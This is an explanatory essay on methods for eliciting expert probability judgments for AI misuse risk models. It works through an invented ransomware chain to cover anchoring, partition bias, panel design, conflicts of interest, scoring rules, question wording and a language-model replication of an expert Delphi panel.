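Direct estimates have their own biases. Carlson and Yates (1989) found in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* that people often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, as if they were averaging the two probabilities. If people also average the probabilities of required steps, they might put a chain of four independent 60% steps near 60%, when the correct answer is 13%.

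These replies show that a long chain need not be wrong, but they don't make the experts' answers less vulnerable. The objection is strongest where the steps are nearly certain, where success at one step strongly predicts success at the next, or where the attacker could take another path. It is weak where records support each number.

### Staying close to the supplied baseline

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has already seen. Murray and colleagues give each expert the full risk model and its supporting information, including historical rates, before the expert makes a first estimate. This saves the expert from researching the baseline, but it also supplies an anchor for every answer about AI.

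In the invented ransomware model, suppose an expert believes AI would raise the chance of gaining access from 0.5 to 0.6. If the expert's answer drifts 30% of the way back toward the baseline, it becomes 0.57, and the estimated damage added by AI falls from $8 million a year to $5.6 million. Such drift would understate both the harm from a system that helps attackers and the benefit of one that helps defenders.

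Experts can resist a bad baseline if they notice it. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer twelve values, three of them false, and he objected to all three. Two were too high. For the third, they had cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%. He replied that he didn't expect this step to be a significant obstacle, and that about 60% of the files would often be enough for extortion.

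Murray and colleagues concluded that their review process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks. But a reviewer who noticed only half of all errors would still catch all three false values one time in eight. The modelers had moved those values by 35, 20 and 65 percentage points, so the result is little evidence of how well a reviewer would catch smaller errors, or errors he has not been warned to look for. They also did not publish the reviewer's comments on the nine genuine values, so readers cannot tell whether he picked out the false ones or criticized most of what he read. Each baseline in their nine cyber models also had only one expert reviewer.

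The test also cannot measure anchoring. The reviewer proposed 60% after seeing a false baseline of 85%, but without it he might have given the original 50%, or he might still have said 60%. The modelers could measure anchoring by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups and showing each group a different baseline. Suppose one group saw 50% and answered 55% on average, while the other saw 85% and answered 69%. The 35-point gap in the baselines would have produced a 14-point gap in the answers, an anchoring weight of 0.4 (14/35).

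### Ways to reduce the effects

Each expert could list the main routes to the harm and estimate its total probability before seeing the model, then study the diagram and answer again. The first answers can't depend on the modeler's categories or baselines, and the lists may expose missing branches. But the Stanford doctors gave too little probability to diagnoses nobody had named, and experts working without the diagram will also forget some routes, so it makes sense to keep both sets of answers and ask the experts to explain large changes. The evidence for this order is indirect, because the experiments show how a layout affects people's answers but not how much answering first reduces that effect.

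Experts could also build their own models. This frees them from the modeler's structure and shows where they disagree about how an attack works. But it takes much more of their time and leaves the analyst with categories that don't match from one expert to the next. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses this problem. The analyst could also average the models' totals instead of their parts.

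An easier check is to show different layouts to different experts. Experiments on partition dependence use this method, so there is good evidence that it can reveal the bias. Assigning the layouts at random keeps one layout from dominating the result, but it doesn't bring the average back to what the experts believe. In the earlier example, half the panel would put biological attacks at 19% and half at 13%, for an average of 16%, even though everyone believes 10%.

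Answers from two layouts allow a statistical correction. The gap between the answers is w × (1/3 − 1/6), so a gap of 6.7 percentage points means that w is 0.4, and the formula then gives the original belief of 10%. But small errors have large effects. If the experts round their answers to 20% and 15%, the corrected belief is 14%. If they round to 20% and 10%, it is zero. A panel of nine is too small for this correction when it is split into two groups whose members also disagree about the facts. Comparing the two sets of answers is more useful as a warning that the layout matters.

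The modeler can also choose better categories. Equal shares do no harm when the categories are about equally likely, so a rough first round could show which ones to merge or split. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail and spelling out the alternatives to the one being judged. For a node such as "gains access", the modeler would list the main ways an attempt can fail beside the main ways it can succeed. They offer this as a suggestion for reducing overconfidence and did not test whether it makes judgments more accurate.

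Changing how experts express their answers helps less. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking has a weaker effect when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask experts how many of 1,000 attempts would succeed. But the mechanics were estimating numbers of cars out of 100 and still neglected half of what was missing. Asking for a range doesn't solve the problem either, because in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people who gave a lower and an upper probability still showed partition dependence. An expert's whole range can therefore shift with the number of categories on the form.

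## Choosing which experts answer which questions

The six numbers in the invented ransomware model call on several professions, and few people know more than one of them well:

| Values | Who knows them best | What those people may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, attempts per group | Criminologists and analysts who track criminal groups | How often each technical step succeeds |
| Gaining access, spreading, locking data | Security practitioners who investigate break-ins or test defenses | How many attempts fail unnoticed |
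| Damage per success | Loss adjusters, who assess insurance claims | What uninsured victims lose |
| Effect of AI on any of these | AI evaluators, who test what AI systems can do | How criminals and victims behave |

The last row applies to all the others, because AI could change all six values. An evaluator may know that a system can find software flaws but not how many criminals would use it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on thought that meaningful estimates require people who know both the field and AI, and that such people are even scarcer than ordinary specialists.

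In a biological misuse model, the relevant knowledge is divided among more specialists. Suppose a small group tries to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. Terrorism researchers could estimate how many groups would try, microbiologists whether a group could grow the pathogen, aerosol specialists how many people a release would infect, and epidemiologists how many would die. Hardly anyone has seen a biological attack, whereas some security practitioners have followed a ransomware attack from beginning to end. The epidemiologists' answer also depends on which pathogen the other experts have in mind. If it doesn't pass between people, deaths will be roughly proportional to the number of people the release infects, but if it spreads easily, that number may matter much less.

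### One panel for the whole model

Murray and colleagues had the same experts answer every question about their ransomware model, because estimating one value often helps with estimating the others. For example, an expert who has just thought through how an attacker gets in already has a specific attack in mind when estimating how far it spreads.

A single panel also lets the modelers keep each expert's views together by taking all the values in each simulation draw from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose half the experts think an AI system would double each of three values, and the other half think it would change nothing. The product of the three values then rises eightfold in half the draws and stays the same in the rest, so it rises by a factor of 4.5 on average. If three separate panels, each divided in the same way, supplied one value each, the draws would mix the two views. The average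 factor would be 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, and only one draw in eight would show an eightfold rise.

Whether that mixing does harm depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree about how useful AI is in general, one side may be right about all three values, and mixing makes that possibility look less likely than it is. But if some people tend to answer too high and others too low, separate panels have an advantage, because errors from different people partly cancel along a chain while one person's errors build up.

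Panel members are hard to recruit. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts who had an established record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, but only nine (21%) accepted. The modelers describe them as a convenience sample. Because the work takes so much time, the people who accept may differ from those who are too busy.

Security experts also have to answer questions outside their specialty. The nine on the panel disagreed most about frequencies and damage, which criminologists and loss adjusters know best. Their answers cannot show whether people from those professions would have agreed more closely.

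### Separate panels and what they assume

In the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission organized expert panels by subject for NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at nuclear power plants. One panel considered six issues inside the reactor vessel, including how much hydrogen would form. Another considered eight issues about radioactive releases, such as how much material would escape from the containment building. Gorham, Murfin and Amos reported on a panel that considered how the plant's structures would respond. For some issues that affect how often the reactor core is damaged, the project's own staff served as the panel. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists choosing experts with diverse opinions as one of the method's principles. Such experts are easier to find when a panel needs only one specialty.

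The panels' subjects were connected. Burning hydrogen can raise the pressure inside the containment building, so anyone estimating whether the building will hold has to assume how much hydrogen has formed.

In the ransomware model, the panel that estimates spreading has to assume what "access" means. Suppose 40% of attempts give the attacker an ordinary employee's account and 10% give an administrator's account, for a 0.5 chance of access. The attacker then spreads from 30% of the employee accounts and 80% of the administrator accounts, so the correct value for spreading is (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8)/0.5 = 0.4. Even if the access panel correctly answers 0.5, a spreading panel that pictures only administrator accounts would answer 0.8. That answer is correct for administrator accounts, but it would double the estimated annual damage from $40 million to $80 million.

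The panel estimating spread needs to know which kinds of access AI makes easier, as well as the new total chance of access. If AI raised that chance to 0.6 by helping attackers capture more employee accounts, administrator accounts would make up a smaller share of the compromised accounts, and the probability of spreading given access would fall from 0.4 to about 0.38. Annual damage would then be $46 million, rather than the $48 million calculated with 0.4.

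Separate panels also need more people. Three panels of nine could split the published ransomware model's 50 questions, with one panel answering the 30 about attack steps, another the 10 about frequencies and the third the 10 about damage. This would require 27 people and, at the same acceptance rate, 129 invitations.

### When separate answers fit together

*Coherent Frameworks for Statistical Inference serving Integrating Decision Support Systems* (Smith, Barons and Leonelli, 2015) works out when a decision maker can combine several panels' answers as if they were one person's consistent beliefs, with applications to nuclear emergencies and food poverty in Britain. The panels first have to agree on the variables, how these depend on one another, the decisions under consideration and how to value the outcomes, but they don't have to agree on the numbers. In *A decision support system for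 addressing food security in the UK* (2020), each panel adopts every other panel's models and judgments in that other panel's field.

Given that agreement, and answers that are sufficient for the calculation, four conditions guarantee that the combined result is consistent and that each panel can revise its numbers alone:

- Given what everybody knows, the panels' uncertain rates are independent. Learning the true rate of access would not change the estimate for spreading.
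- Each panel's own evidence is informative only about its own rates.
- No panel holds evidence that would change another panel's estimates.
- The shared evidence and the panels' own evidence together cover everything the model uses.

The first condition fails easily. Suppose both panels are unsure how well companies defend themselves. If defenses are weak, the rates of access and spreading are 0.7 and 0.6, and if defenses are strong, they are 0.3 and 0.2. Panels that consider the two cases equally likely report averages of 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.20. But both rates are higher when defenses are weak, so the average of their product is (0.42 + 0.06)/2 = 0.24, and annual damage is $48 million instead of $40 million. The modeler can fix this by adding a node for the strength of defenses and asking both panels about each of its states. In the ransomware study, the level of AI capability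 partly serves this purpose, because experts estimate every affected value for the same stated level.

The panels also have to pass on the right summaries. *Bayesian decision support for complex systems with many distributed experts* (Leonelli and Smith, 2015) develops algorithms in which panels send one another expected utility scores, which measure how good or bad the outcome will be on average. In the ransomware chain, the panels could work backward from the damage without needing to see how one another reached their answers. The loss adjusters pass on an expected loss of $200,000 for each locked network. The panel on locking multiplies this by 0.5 and passes on $100,000 for each attacker who has spread. The panel on spreading turns this into $40,000 for each attacker with access, and the panel on access turns that into $20,000 for each attempt. With 2,000 attempts, the total is $40 million.

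If the panels' uncertainties are independent, their averages are enough to calculate an average total, but measuring its uncertainty requires more. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) describes decisions that need only a few summaries, such as the average of a quantity and the average of its square. If access has a mean of 0.5, spreading has a mean of 0.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages of their squares are 0.26 and 0.17. Multiplying these and subtracting 0.20² gives a variance of 0.0042, so the product has a standard deviation of about 0.065. A simulation that reports percentiles needs each panel's full distribution. Smith and colleagues describe a European system for nuclear emergencies whose modules ended up passing only averages to one another, which in effect discarded the uncertainty.

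They also give an example in which the combined answer is five times too high. One panel estimates how often a food becomes contaminated, and another how often quality controls fail. The first panel sees only that 50 of 100 items were contaminated, and the second sees only that controls failed for 50 of the same 100 items. Each panel answers 0.5, and multiplying gives a 0.25 chance that contaminated food reaches the public. In the full data, both problems occur together in only five items, so the chance is about 0.05. If the second panel had reported how often controls fail for contaminated food, which is 5 times in 50, the product would have been 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

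Records that count only completed attacks, as many public ones do, cause a different problem, because neither panel can use them to revise its estimate without knowing the other's. Suppose the records show that attackers gain access and spread in 20% of attempts, but not where the other attempts stopped. The rates could be 0.8 for gaining access and 0.25 for spreading after that, or 0.4 and 0.5. Smith and colleagues recommend rules about which evidence panels may use when they update separately. Evidence that those rules exclude can still be used to check the combined result.

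### Specialists and generalist forecasters

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, could ease the shortage of specialists. Some participants in the Jackson workshop thought superforecasters could match specialists on certain tasks. Others doubted this would hold for highly technical questions, such as how much a particular AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

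AI experts and superforecasters can give similar answers to broad questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

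Both groups may rely on the same news and research, so similar answers are not evidence of accuracy. The survey closed in June 2026, and most of its questions will take years to settle. Even the short-term ones are hard to score, because the outcome will be known long before anyone can say which forecast applied. For example, the median expert expected Americans to report cybercrime losses of $25 billion to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid.

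These questions also concern totals and government decisions, so they provide little evidence about who would better estimate an attacker's chance of spreading through a network. Forecasters seem best suited to nodes with a public record and a trend, such as the number of reported attacks, and specialists to nodes that depend on how a technique works. Seed questions could test that division for a particular panel.

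Forecasters can also help without supplying numbers. Murray and colleagues had superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion between rounds. Outsiders may be more willing to challenge a specialist whose funding or career depends on the answer. Another Nuclear Regulatory Commission report on elicitation treats selecting specialists, generalists and "normative experts" (people trained in probability and elicitation) as separate tasks.

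### Assigning the questions

For most AI risk models, a small panel that answers every question, with specialists added for a few important nodes, seems to use scarce experts better than either design alone. In the invented model, damage and attempts per group contributed most of the uncertainty, so the first specialists added should be loss adjusters and criminologists rather than more security practitioners. A core panel of five plus three people from each of those professions would total 11 experts, and recruiting them would take about 53 invitations at the ransomware study's acceptance rate.

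1. **List the knowledge each node needs.** Name the experience that would help someone answer, such as having investigated break-ins at small companies, and note where the answer also requires knowledge of AI.
2. **Recruit people who span fields first.** They answer the whole model and can spot places where two specialties use the same word differently. If nobody knows both AI and insurance losses, pair an evaluator with a loss adjuster and let them question each other before they answer.
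3. **Assign specialists to the nodes that matter most.** Make one panel responsible for each of these nodes, and for any input that several nodes share, such as the strength of companies' defenses.
4. **Write down what passes between panels.** For spreading, the note might read: "The attacker controls at least one account on the company's network. In 80% of cases it is an ordinary employee's account, and in 20% an administrator's." Give every panel the same description of the AI system, and ask for probabilities given the previous step.
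5. **Keep track of the evidence.** Record which panel used which data. If a dataset covers several nodes at once, the modeler should hold it back to check the combined result.
6. **Return to later panels when earlier answers change.** If the access panel decides that AI mainly helps attackers capture employee accounts, the 80% in the note is out of date, and the spreading panel should answer again.
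7. **Compare the specialists with the core panel.** Where their answers differ widely, ask both groups to describe the case they had in mind before deciding whose number to use.

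## Dealing with experts who have a stake in the answer

The people who know most about what an AI system can do often work for the company that sells it. If one of them estimates that the system adds little to an attacker's chance of gaining access, the modeler can't tell from the estimate alone whether it reflects test results or the expert's hopes for the company.

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes cognitive biases, which are faulty mental processes such as anchoring, from motivational biases, which shift a judgment because of what the person wants or fears. Some bidders underestimate a project's costs to win the contract, but a motivational bias need not be deliberate. Software developers underestimate how long their work will take even when nobody gains from a short estimate.

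Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all motivational biases hard to correct. Some cognitive errors are easy to correct, because people who rate "A and B" as likelier than A alone usually accept the mistake once an analyst explains the logic. But an employee who says that AI raises the chance of access only from 0.5 to 0.52 has broken no rule of probability, so an analyst has no logical error to point out.

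One of their remedies is a hypothetical bet. If an expert gives a median of 30 attempts a year, the analyst asks whether the expert would rather win a prize if the true number is above 30 or below it. An expert who believes the median should be indifferent. Most prefer one side, and the analyst can then easily persuade them to move the estimate. The bet can expose wishful thinking that the expert hasn't noticed, but an expert who is misreporting on purpose can claim to be indifferent.

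### Stakes in both directions

An expert who owns shares in an AI company or works for one has a reason to give low estimates of harm. Security vendors have a reason to give high estimates because they sell more when customers expect more attacks, and so do researchers and campaigners whose funding depends on AI being dangerous. People who have published a forecast may defend it, whether it was high or low. A government adviser may fear blame for a missed warning more than blame for a false alarm. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note that some risk assessments are deliberately cautious at every step, and errors in the same direction build up along a chain of estimates.

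A stake in an AI company may bias an expert's risk estimate upward as well as downward. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 10–25% while continuing to build it. A high figure might serve a company by making its products sound powerful or by supporting rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Adjusting every company employee's estimate upward could therefore make some estimates less accurate.

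### Whether affiliation predicts estimates

Surveys have found little difference between people at AI companies and other experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers in industry gave a slightly higher probability that human-level AI would turn out extremely well (12.75% against 10%), and both groups gave a 5% probability that it would turn out extremely badly.

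The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts of AI progress by computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups were statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced about 20. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that the median AI company employee and the median academic economist both expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year.

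These results make a large gap between typical members of each group unlikely, at least on broad questions. They are weaker evidence about the people with the most at stake, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The results also concern extinction, AI progress and economic growth, not the steps of a cyberattack.

Who agrees to answer may matter more. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the experts LEAP set out to represent but 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent concern, made up 14% of the first group and 28% of the second. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this and saw no meaningful change, though reweighting can correct only for traits that researchers have recorded. Self-selection can have a much larger effect.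 In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median member of a Harvard audience put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50% before the event, compared with 5% among the AI researchers, though the two surveys also differed in wording and date.

Even a clear gap between the estimates of AI company employees and outsiders would not show that a job had biased anyone. Suppose the median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 3% among employees and 8% among academics. People who believe 8% may turn down jobs at AI companies or leave them, and employees may have seen evidence that academics haven't. Equal medians could also hide a bias, if people join AI companies because they expect AI to be powerful, which raises their risk estimates, and then shade those estimates down.

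Familiarity with AI safety also complicates the comparison. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But worry may also lead people to study the subject.

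Researchers could separate these explanations better with a long-running panel, by comparing members' answers before and after they change employers. They could also tell a random half of a large panel that their names will be published beside their estimates. Any difference between the two halves' estimates would measure the effect of being identified, though not the effect of private hopes.

### Why paying for accuracy is not enough

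Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to earn the most by stating what they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, reduces the payment in proportion to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an expert who believes the probability is 0.5 can earn between $0 and $1,000. Answering 0.4 instead reduces the expected payment by $1,000 × 0.1² = $10, a small loss for someone whose shares or contracts depend on the estimate.

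The rule also requires an outcome, but many questions in a risk model depend on a condition that may never hold. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 2% if AI progress through 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. At most one of those conditions can come true, so at least one set of answers will never be scored. If a condition has a 10% chance of occurring, the expected cost of answering 0.4 falls from $10 to $1.

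Catastrophes also distort payment incentives. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that an expert who can be paid only if the disaster doesn't happen does best by reporting a probability of zero.

Experts have some incentive to answer honestly even if each answer has only a small chance of being checked. A modeler could announce that an uplift trial will test one of ten attack steps, chosen at random after the experts have answered. Experts would then maximize their expected payment by answering honestly about all ten steps, but the payment for the tested step would have to be ten times as large to keep the incentive as strong as if every step were tested.

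### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another. The organizer recruits people with good track records, divides them into two separate teams and asks both the same questions. Each person's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median grows. If the other team is honest and well informed, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

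But the prize rewards only agreement. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all win by giving the same answer, whether that is zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. The careful answer is the only stable one if the prize justifies the effort, careful forecasters expect one another to reach the same answer, and everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work.

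In June 2021 they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered $100 to the five best forecasters in each of the two scored groups:

| How the researchers scored the forecasts | Median error of best guesses | Median error of full ranges |
|---|---|---|
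| Against the real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Against superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the average error of the unscored group. Reciprocal scoring worked as well as scoring against real outcomes for best guesses and slightly less well for ranges. Both worked better than no scoring.

This is good evidence that the method encourages effort, but not that it corrects motivational bias, because the participants had no reason to want a particular answer. Lehmann also notes that they were predicting superforecasters, whom they may have trusted to be close to the truth. But if two teams of experts each expect the other to bias its estimates downward, the prize rewards them for doing the same.

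Small panels may also discourage experts from using their specialist knowledge. Karger and colleagues suppose that each forecaster has a 10% chance of finding an obscure fact. A team of 50 would almost certainly find it, since the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. A team of four would miss it 66% of the time, so a specialist on the other team might earn more by ignoring the fact, even though the modeler recruited specialists for such knowledge.

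Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misread. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error involving a question that asked panelists to predict what the panel would later say. The institute revised its report as a result. Someone who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose "rapid progress" may think the probability of rapid progress is much higher or lower than 30%.

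Researchers have tested another method, the Bayesian truth serum, on people who did have a reason to distort their answers. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer, and their reward is calculated from both. In an experiment Lehmann describes, people who had to donate part of their earnings gave 44%. People who only had to state an amount said 77%, but this fell to 47% when researchers told them that honest answers would earn the most. The researchers didn't explain the scoring, so the result shows the effect of that assurance rather than of the method. The assurance can also be false, because groups can sometimes earn more by coordinating on dishonest answers.

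Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind and does not yet recommend any for practical use. His analysis assumes that respondents care only about the reward, not about how anyone will use their answers. This is unlikely to be true of experts with a stake.

### When one of five panelists shifts an answer tenfold

Suppose five experts estimate the attempts per group in the invented ransomware model, and their honest answers are 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28. Each additional attempt per group adds $2 million to annual damage. The expert who believes 20 works for a security vendor and says 200, or works for an AI company and says 2:

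| Answers | Mean | Damage using the mean | Median | Damage using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 16, 20, 24, 28 | 20 | $40 million | 20 | $40 million |
| 12, 16, 24, 28, 200 | 56 | $112 million | 24 | $48 million |
| 2, 12, 16, 24, 28 | 16.4 | $32.8 million | 16 | $32 million |

The mean nearly triples when the expert overstates the number but falls by less than a fifth when the expert understates it. The median moves by a fifth in either direction.

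A leave-one-out check recalculates the mean without each expert in turn. In the exaggerated case, the mean is 20 without the vendor's expert and between 63 and 67 without any one of the others, so the source of the high figure is obvious. In the played-down case, the five means run from 13.5 to 20, and no expert stands out as clearly. Repeating the check on the logarithms of the answers would make the answer of 2 stand out, because multiplying or dividing an answer by ten shifts its logarithm by the same amount.

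The check shows how much an expert's answer changes the total, but not why the expert gave that answer. The expert who said 200 might be the only one who has seen a criminal group's internal records. The modeler can ask for the evidence behind the answer and report the total with and without that answer, rather than deleting it. Leaving out one expert at a time may miss the combined effect of two who share an employer, so the modeler should also leave out everyone with the same employer or funder as a group.

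Small shifts in an expert's answers are harder to find. Suppose one of five experts who otherwise agree lowers their estimates of all six probabilities in the model by 20%. No single answer looks strange, and each mean falls by only 4%, but the product of the six means falls by 22%.

### Rules about who may answer

The usual safeguards each deal with part of the problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts, some of whom may work for organizations with an interest in AI, and argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits the influence of those interests. Anonymity protects employees whose honest answers would anger their employers. But it doesn't stop anyone from deliberately biasing an answer, and it keeps readers from comparing panelists' answers with their interests. A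 stake can also affect the questions, so the study discloses that its funder, an Australian bank, reviewed the design.

Modelers could publish each estimate under a code instead of the expert's name, along with the expert's type of employer and any financial interest. On a panel of nine, colleagues might still recognize one another from these details, so modelers could share the details only with an independent reviewer.

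Balanced panels bring opposing views into the open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one such panel, made up of 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about the danger from AI. But balance doesn't guarantee that biases cancel. If the true value is 20 and one expert doubles it while another halves it, the mean of their estimates is 25. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also warn that pressure to reach consensus can strengthen individual biases.

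Exclusion is stricter. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food risks for the European Union, adopted an independence policy in 2017 that a modeler could adapt:

| EFSA's rule | Possible version for an AI risk panel |
|---|---|
| Experts declare their interests, and EFSA publishes the declarations. | Experts declare jobs, shares, clients, funders and past forecasts about AI. |
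| People who work for or invest in affected companies cannot join a panel. | Nobody estimates the effect of a system whose developer employs them or in which they hold shares, apart from broad investment funds. |
| A two-year wait follows the end of such a job. | The same wait applies, and shares kept after leaving count as a current interest. |
| Private companies may supply at most 25% of an expert's research budget. | The limit also covers charities and advocacy groups with a position on AI risk. |
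| Experts with a conflict can give evidence at a hearing but not help decide the conclusions. | Company staff explain their tests but supply no estimates. |

Such rules shrink an already small pool. If a third of qualified people had disqualifying ties, the ransomware study's 43 invitations would have produced about six panelists instead of nine.

US seismic hazard studies keep interested experts involved by separating the job of arguing for a model from the job of judging it. In the 1997 guidelines of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), "proponents" argue for a particular model of how earthquakes behave, and "evaluators" question them and judge how much support each model deserves. One person can take both roles at different times but must make clear which one applies. In an AI risk study, a developer's staff and its critics could both act as proponents, and only the evaluators'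 probabilities would enter the risk model.

The evaluators need independence too. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues drew on thought that no organization should both sell services to an AI developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a topic for research. Evaluators would still depend on what developers choose to show them, and a company may hide a danger it hasn't fixed if disclosing it could lead to a lawsuit. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who report such risks early.

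## Wording the questions and running the sessions

Suppose a modeler wants to know how often ransomware attackers who enter a company's network go on to disable its backups. If asked "Could AI help attackers disable backups?", an expert could just say yes. Asking for a probability is better, but two experts who know the same facts could still answer 20% and 80% because one pictures a bank and the other a dentist's office.

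### What a conditional question has to fix

A usable question describes one situation closely enough that every expert considers the same one. For the backup question, the conditions might be:

| Condition | Wording | Likely confusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Ten professional criminals with $1 million to spend | Some experts picture amateurs, others a state agency |
| Target | A company with 75 to 250 employees | Larger companies tend to have better defenses |
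| Time | Attempts made during 2027 | Experts have different years in mind |
| AI access | The group can use a described AI system without its safeguards | Some experts assume the system will refuse to help |
| Defenses | Antivirus software and a firewall, but nobody watching for alerts at night | Some experts assume companies will respond to AI by improving security |
| Earlier steps | The group has entered the network, gained administrator rights and spread | Some experts give a share of all attempts |

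The question could then be: "Of 1,000 such attempts, in how many would the group delete or lock every backup copy?" The word "every" matters because Murray and colleagues, like most modelers, treat each step as either a success or a failure, while real attackers often succeed only partly.

The actor and target come from the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues gave their panel. The experts also had to allow for steps that attackers repeat, because one probability for spreading covered every move from machine to machine. Suppose an attacker has to move three times, with a 0.7 chance of success the first time and 0.95 after that, because a method that has worked once usually works again. The correct answer is 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.63, but an expert who pictures a single move would say 0.7.

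Questions about counts need the same care. The modelers arrived at the baseline of 10 criminal groups by starting with an estimated 200 groups of the right size and keeping only those that attack companies of this size, both steal and lock data, and get in through software flaws. During the panel's discussion, somebody pointed out that AI could lead more of the 200 to switch to this kind of attack. The question should state whether to count groups that switch. If they are counted, the model's total will rise by more than overall ransomware damage does, because those groups will carry out fewer attacks of other kinds.

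### Which earlier steps to take as given

Each probability in a chain should be conditional on all the earlier steps, but Murray and colleagues asked their experts to assume only that the previous step had succeeded. They argue that both conditions give the same chance of a successful attack, because an attack fails if any step fails.

That reason isn't enough. The shortcut works if nobody can complete the previous step without having completed all the ones before it. It also works if those steps make no further difference to the chance of success. Otherwise the expert will include attackers who have already failed. Suppose 1,000 intruders try to gain administrator rights, then map the network, then spread, and that some can map the network without administrator rights:

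| Intruders | Number | Map the network | Map the network and spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| With administrator rights | 500 | 450 | 360 |
| Without administrator rights | 500 | 300 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 420 |

Among intruders who have completed both earlier steps, 360 of 450 spread, which is 0.8, so the true chance of completing all three steps is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Among all intruders who have mapped the network, whether or not they gained administrator rights, 420 of 750 spread, which is 0.56. Using that figure instead gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.25, so the model would underestimate the chance of success by 30%. If gaining administrator rights set off alarms that made spreading harder, the model would overestimate it.

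The published ransomware model has these three steps in the same order. Murray and colleagues assume in their notes on the baseline for spreading that the attacker already has higher privileges, a condition from two steps earlier. At least one panelist also reasoned about the final step as if every earlier one had succeeded. The answers may therefore be better than the instruction, but an expert who followed the instruction exactly would have estimated something different from one who didn't.

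All 1,000 intruders in the example could be using the same AI system, so stating the system's capability accounts for only some of the dependence between steps. The safer instruction is "assume that every earlier step has succeeded". This wording adds no questions, because a chain needs one probability per step either way.

### A question about ransoms that experts read in two ways

The worksheet for the ransomware study listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was meant to be about how AI would change the size of that payment, but it was worded to cover the mean ransom across all successful attacks, including those where the victim pays nothing. The model's baseline for that mean is $165,000 (30% of $550,000). The nine human experts nevertheless estimated the payment from victims who pay.

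The ambiguity came to light when Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the study with language models in place of the experts. Each panel had five members, and in both panels four of the five started from $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question to state that the victim had paid. The median first-round answers were:

| Panel | Lowest AI level, original wording | Lowest AI level, new wording | Highest AI level, original wording | Highest AI level, new wording |
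|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | $550,000 | Not asked | $750,000 | Not asked |
| GPT-5.1 | $180,000 | $575,000 | $220,000 | $700,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $175,000 | $575,000 | $575,000 | $1,000,000 |

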